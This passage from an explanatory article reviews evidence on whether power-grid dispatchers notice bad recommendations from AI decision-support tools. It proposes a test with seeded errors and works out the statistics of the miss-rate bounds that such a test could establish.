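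According to the thesis, the lead engineer for the optimisation tool and a control-room researcher at TenneT reviewed the screen design in separate 60-minute online sessions. No dispatchers took part, because staff shortages made their time hard to get. Koster also argues that a test with dispatchers would have meant less at such an early stage.

Both reviewers liked the timeline, which lets a dispatcher see how well a saved plan holds up as the forecasts change. The lead engineer compared it to watching rain clouds move on a weather radar. The researcher found the panel for managing optimisation reports confusing and thought it drew attention to something that didn't directly help with decisions.

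They also disagreed with parts of the idea itself. The lead engineer thought that an optimiser should ideally work alone once someone has set the constraints. Koster answers that people need to test their own ideas to stay motivated and keep learning, and that dispatchers know things the software does not. Koster also found that solving congestion gave dispatchers pride and satisfaction, which makes this answer plausible, but the dispatchers in the study were not asked whether they wanted to steer an optimiser through several rounds. Steering would also take more work than the current GridOptions, which the three TenneT dispatchers rated as no work at all.

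### Would agents from L2RPN get a similar reception?

None of these studies gave dispatchers advice from the kind of agent that competes in L2RPN. ACAT's neural network only checks steps that another algorithm has worked out. GridOptions searches and optimises, and has no trained policy.

Some of the engineer's objections to ACAT would be easy to avoid. A developer can quickly replace bus numbers with substation names, and L2RPN agents don't shed load. His broader objection, that the advice did not match normal practice, could apply even more strongly to agents that split substations in unfamiliar combinations. GridOptions is a better guide to what dispatchers accept, but its users could compare the loadings hour by hour and sometimes already knew the switching from memory. They would not know from memory most of the 20 actions that Baidu's agent used to keep the grid running for four hours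 in the December scenario.

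## Do dispatchers catch bad recommendations?

No published study with grid dispatchers appears to have used seeded errors. The closest evidence comes from experiments with other people doing other work.

### What the grid studies can and cannot show

Viebahn and colleagues say their test of GridOptions had no situations in which the AI "would give a less ideal solution", and they suggest adding some in later tests. They would also like to study how dispatchers recover from errors, but the eight dispatchers made too few mistakes for that.

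The three TenneT dispatchers the researchers recorded never skipped the detailed table of line loadings, which is reassuring. But GridOptions calculates the numbers in that table, so reading it will show a dispatcher the overloads that the tool has calculated but not any it has missed.

The test conditions also favoured careful checking. Viebahn and colleagues expect people to check a tool more when they have little trust in it and a low workload, and the three dispatchers reported no workload at all.

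In PNNL's test of ACAT, the engineer's refusals look like under-reliance, but we can't tell from them whether he could distinguish good advice from bad. Someone who refuses everything rejects every bad recommendation without judging any of them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, adopts a definition that avoids this problem. It treats appropriate reliance as people's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect advice and act on the distinction.

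Two rates are needed to measure how well a dispatcher tells bad recommendations from good ones. Let $h$ be the share of bad recommendations that the dispatcher refuses and $f$ the share of good ones that the dispatcher refuses. The difference $h - f$ is zero for anyone who refuses without regard to quality. The table uses the invented assistant from the first section, with 90 good recommendations and 10 bad ones.

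| Dispatcher | Bad ones refused | Good ones refused | $h - f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 10 of 10 | 90 of 90 | 0 |
| Refuses one in ten at random | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 0 |
| Checks each one | 8 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 0.78 |

If one dispatcher checks each of a hundred recommendations and refuses ten, and another refuses ten at random, a study that records only how often people follow the advice would give both the same result.

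None of the grid studies provides both rates. The German TSOs' staff saw only sound proposals and accepted them all, so $f$ is zero and $h$ is unknown. Both rates are unknown for ACAT. In PNNL's 2023 experiments, people often improved on the tool's advice. But Anderson and colleagues compare the size of interventions, and an unnecessarily large intervention is a different fault from one that endangers the grid. Their abstract does not mention deliberately bad advice.

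### AI4REALNET's evaluation protocol

AI4REALNET is the most likely source of better evidence, because it has TSOs among its partners, an interface for showing advice to dispatchers, and a written test plan. The plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios across electricity grids, railways and air traffic control, according to *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two validation campaigns that are meant to produce all the results.

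Many of the indicators concern the software, such as its reliability, efficiency and ability to adapt. The project has also built "perturbation agents", which simulate cyberattacks and failures, and it measures how well an AI system recovers from them. The protocol also uses InteractiveAI to measure the workload, trust and user experience of the people involved. CORDIS lists further measures of human-AI collaboration and long-term effects but gives no method for calculating them.

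The progress report does not mention deliberately planted errors or a measure of how often people catch bad advice. One of the 62 indicators may measure this, but trust and workload ratings would not.

The perturbation agents could help fill the gap. If one distorts the measurements an agent receives, the agent may recommend something unsuitable, and the experimenters would know why. AI4REALNET uses these distortions to test the software. Showing the resulting recommendations to a dispatcher would also test whether the dispatcher notices the unsuitable ones.

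The report covers the project up to the end of September 2025 and gives no results from trials with operators. As of May 2026, only one title on the project's CORDIS publication list, TenneT's evaluation of GridOptions, indicates a test with users. The others are mostly about algorithms, simulated environments or frameworks for human-AI work. Slides published by LF Energy list further software releases planned for September 2026 and March 2027. Trials may have taken place since the integration planned at RTE for April 2026, but no results have been published so far.

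### An experiment that varied the advice

*Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2024) studied people making a high-stakes decision with a recommender system, which suggested a solution and left the final choice to them. The two-phase study compared groups that differed in how reliable the recommender was, how they assessed its solution, and how much relevant information they had.

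Participants who received the kind of information the recommender used to generate its suggestions performed better, relied less on bad advice, and had trust that better matched the system's quality. They could also identify when they should not follow the recommender.

This is evidence that people can learn where an adviser is weak if they see the same information it receives. It applies only partly to control rooms. The study's abstract doesn't identify the decision or the participants, and it gives neither the number of participants nor a miss rate. Nothing in the study's record, which is in a US Department of Energy database, suggests that the task involved a grid or that the participants were dispatchers.

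Even if the participants had been dispatchers, seeing the information the recommender used would help them catch a bad recommendation based on good data, but not one based on wrong data. To catch the second kind, they would need another source, such as live output from the wind farm.

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) describes a related experiment that compared two ways of making a recommender transparent. Some participants saw information about the task, and others saw explanations of the algorithm. Both groups agreed with the final decisions equally often, but those who saw the task information were less inclined to over-rely on the system and better at identifying the conditions in which it made mistakes.

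Both kinds of transparency made participants more confident in their own decisions and raised mental demand by the same amount, so confidence and workload ratings would not have revealed the difference between them. The result suggests that a grid assistant should show the forecast and the outage behind a recommendation rather than which inputs most influenced a neural network. But this was one experiment outside a control room, and dispatchers already have much of the relevant information on their screens.

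### A control room in a simulated chemical plant

An experiment at the Polytechnic University of Turin came closer to a dispatcher's working conditions. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, simulated a plant that makes formaldehyde, with 80 possible alarms. They divided 92 volunteers equally into four groups:

- Group 1 had paper procedures and alarms with no order of priority.
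- Group 2 had paper procedures and prioritised alarms.
- Group 3 had prioritised alarms and procedures on a screen.
- Group 4 had the same support as group 3, plus suggestions from an AI system that combined a probabilistic model of the plant with reinforcement learning.

The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. Each trained for an hour and then had an hour to handle three incidents of increasing difficulty. In the first, a pressure controller failed and the participant had to operate a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the valve itself failed, so the participant had to diagnose the fault and switch to a backup. In the third, a temperature controller and the control for the cooling water both failed.

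Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* that many people in group 4 followed the familiar on-screen procedures instead of the AI's suggestions, and several did not notice a suggestion straight away. Others skipped crucial steps while using the AI and failed to solve the problem. Some tried to follow the suggestions and the procedures at the same time, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI.

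Amazu and colleagues don't describe any deliberately wrong suggestions, so these observations are weak evidence of whether people catch errors. They are mostly cases of people passing over advice that was probably sound. They are also reported without counts, and the participants were novices on an unfamiliar plant.

Two of the observations are still relevant to dispatchers. Some participants turned to the AI only when they realised they had no time to work through the procedures. If dispatchers do the same, they will rely on an assistant most when they have the least time to check it. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate only on the reactor alarm, but none did, because other alarms kept distracting them. A dispatcher who intends to simulate every recommendation before acting could be distracted in the same way.

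### People who adopt wrong answers

Some evidence from outside control rooms suggests that people rely too much on AI advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examines 122 questions that a system passed to people because the AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was right on 46 and wrong on 76. One form of help, called top-2 assistance, raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right, but by 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could easily be chance ($p = 0.213$). People who saw the model's outputs directly adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

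The participants were not dispatchers, and they had no simulator to test an answer before acting on it. But the setup resembles L2RPN's alarms. If an alarm arrives with the agent's best guess, the dispatcher may anchor on a solution that the agent has little confidence in. An interface could show the problem first and the guess only on request. Nobody has tested whether that would help dispatchers, either.

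### Would experienced dispatchers do better?

There are good reasons to expect dispatchers to catch bad recommendations. They know their own grid better than the Turin students knew their plant after an hour. They also habitually check their tools against other sources, as Koster saw at TenneT, and they have a stronger reason to check than volunteers do because they answer for the result. Even PNNL's engineer, who was not a dispatcher, avoided the load shedding that ACAT often recommended.

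Long shifts and night work could also make dispatchers worse at catching bad recommendations than volunteers in a short experiment. In *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations*, a PNNL presentation, Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) describe teams of three to five dispatchers who typically work 12-hour shifts, alternating between days and nights. They warn that people can tire in as little as 90 minutes, depending on the mental load.

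Routine is probably the bigger worry. Andersen and colleagues use "complacency" to mean following automation even when it is inaccurate and failing to monitor it, and they note that it causes no problem until the automation fails. If one recommendation in 200 is bad and a dispatcher handles one per shift, the dispatcher would see a bad one about every 200 shifts, or roughly once a year. Each uneventful shift makes a thorough check seem more like a waste of time, and the dispatcher's own skill may fade.

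Dispatchers' expertise helps least with unfamiliar topologies, which are what a good search tool is meant to find. A dispatcher knows that a substation normally runs with its coupler closed, but has no experience of how the grid behaves after three unusual splits.

These arguments are partly about different faults. Experience and a simulator should help most with visible faults, while fatigue and routine should do the most harm when the dispatcher has to think of an extra check, such as which remedies will still be available in the evening. The average miss rate over all faults could therefore be low even if dispatchers missed most of the hidden ones.

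### Why eight dispatchers would settle little

If TenneT repeated its test with one seeded error for each of its eight users, all eight could catch theirs even if dispatchers miss one such error in five. If the probability of missing an error is $p$, the chance that all eight catch theirs is $(1-p)^8$, which is 43% at a miss rate of 10% and 17% at a miss rate of 20%.

The usual way to state this is a 95% upper bound, the miss rate at which a perfect result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. For $n$ errors, all caught, it solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

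$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Seeded errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If dispatchers catch all eight errors, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that their miss rate is at most 31%. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 errors, all caught. If they miss one of the eight, the upper bound rises to 47%, and a test that allows for one miss needs 93 errors to show a rate below 5%.

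The formula assumes independent results, and eight dispatchers who see eight errors each would not quite provide 64 of them. If some dispatchers habitually skip the outage check, their misses come in clusters. A common correction divides the number of results by $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the number of errors each person sees and $r$ is the correlation between results from the same person. With $m = 8$ and $r = 0.2$, the 64 results are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 5% to 11%.

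This correction matters when researchers want to generalise to other dispatchers. Testing all eight GridOptions users repeatedly would be a sound way to learn about those eight, but it would reveal much less about dispatchers at RTE or Elia. The test also needs different errors, because if all eight users catch the same overload, that shows only that this overload was easy to see.

Whether a 31% miss rate would be tolerable depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If 5% of its recommendations are bad and dispatchers miss 31% of those, they accept a bad one about once in 65 recommendations. If only 0.5% are bad, they accept one about once in 650. Researchers can measure the assistant's error rate fairly easily by running it on thousands of past situations in the simulator, but they need human participants to measure the miss rate.

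### A test that would answer the question

A convincing test needs working dispatchers, a simulator of the grid they operate, and an assistant whose normal recommendations are good. Independent engineers should check every recommendation beforehand, including those meant to be good, because a dispatcher who rejects one of those may be right.

As an illustration, 24 dispatchers from several TSOs could each handle 60 recommendations, five of them bad. The five would cover the faults described in an earlier section, one of each kind:

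| Fault | How to seed it | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate overload | Use a topology that looked good in the fast calculation and failed the full one | The dispatcher's own simulation |
| Breach of the N-1 rule | Use an agent's action that leaves one outage uncovered | A simulation with outages |
| Dead end | Use a split that will need a slow power plant later, and leave out the start order | A simulation of the later hours, plus the plant's start time |
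| False input | Lower the wind forecast that both the assistant and the simulator read | Live wind output already above the forecast |
| Breach of procedure | Choose a substation with no staff that morning | The staff schedule |

Each error needs a clue that a careful dispatcher could find in the time available. Otherwise, missing the error isn't evidence of poor judgement. Realistic errors should be easy to find, since fast searches already produce many topologies that fail the full check.

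With 24 dispatchers, the test would produce 120 results on bad recommendations. If the dispatchers caught every one, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 2.5%, or 4.4% assuming the same correlation as before. For a single kind of fault, the bound would be 12% even if all 24 dispatchers caught it, so the researchers would have to report the five kinds separately and avoid strong conclusions about any one of them. The test would measure under-reliance much more precisely because it would include 1,320 good recommendations.

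Dispatchers should also solve some problems without any advice. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a bad recommendation had misled them or the problem was too hard. Each dispatcher could get five of these, chosen from the problems that colleagues see with bad advice. At the pace of PNNL's engineer, who needed eight or nine minutes per problem, the whole programme would take about ten hours per dispatcher. That is a lot to ask of short-staffed control rooms like TenneT's.

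The order of the recommendations also matters, because a dispatcher who sees a bad one in the first ten minutes will be suspicious for the rest of the day. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers the design of experiments in which people receive an algorithm's advice repeatedly. In a test of dispatchers, the experimenters could place most of the errors after long runs of good advice and vary their positions to compare early and late misses. They should tell participants that the assistant sometimes errs, but not how often. Five bad recommendations in 60 is probably still far more than a deployed tool would produce, so the test would tend to overstate how well dispatchers catch errors on the job.

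The dispatchers' workload also needs to vary. Half of the bad recommendations could arrive in a calm hour and half during a second incident, while the phone is ringing. Some sessions should take place at the end of a shift.

For each recommendation, the experimenters should log whether the dispatcher noticed it, which simulations the dispatcher ran, whether the dispatcher accepted, changed or refused it, and why. A dispatcher who overlooks a bad recommendation, or refuses it because the substation drawing is hard to read, hasn't caught it. A click can also be a mistake. In the plant experiment, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a window (both buttons were blue). If a dispatcher accepts a bad action but reverses it before it does harm, that should be counted as a recovery, separately from catches.

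The same sessions could measure dispatchers' understanding. In the plant experiment, Amazu and colleagues asked participants at three points in each scenario what was happening, what they planned to do and what result they expected. A grid version could ask a question with a right answer, such as which line will be most heavily loaded at 16:00 if a particular circuit trips. It is safer to ask after the dispatcher has made the decision, because the question may prompt a check that the dispatcher would otherwise have skipped.

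Comparing two interfaces would take a larger test, whether the choice is between one recommendation and several or between a recommendation with and without the forecast it assumes. If dispatchers missed 30% of bad recommendations with one version and 15% with the other, researchers would need about 120 seeded errors for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each dispatcher's results are correlated. A pilot with eight dispatchers could still find the faults that nearly everybody misses, which developers would want to know about first.

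A single round would not show how well dispatchers catch errors after a year of good advice. After several months of daily use, the researchers could repeat a shorter version with the same dispatchers and new errors, then compare each person's results with the first round.
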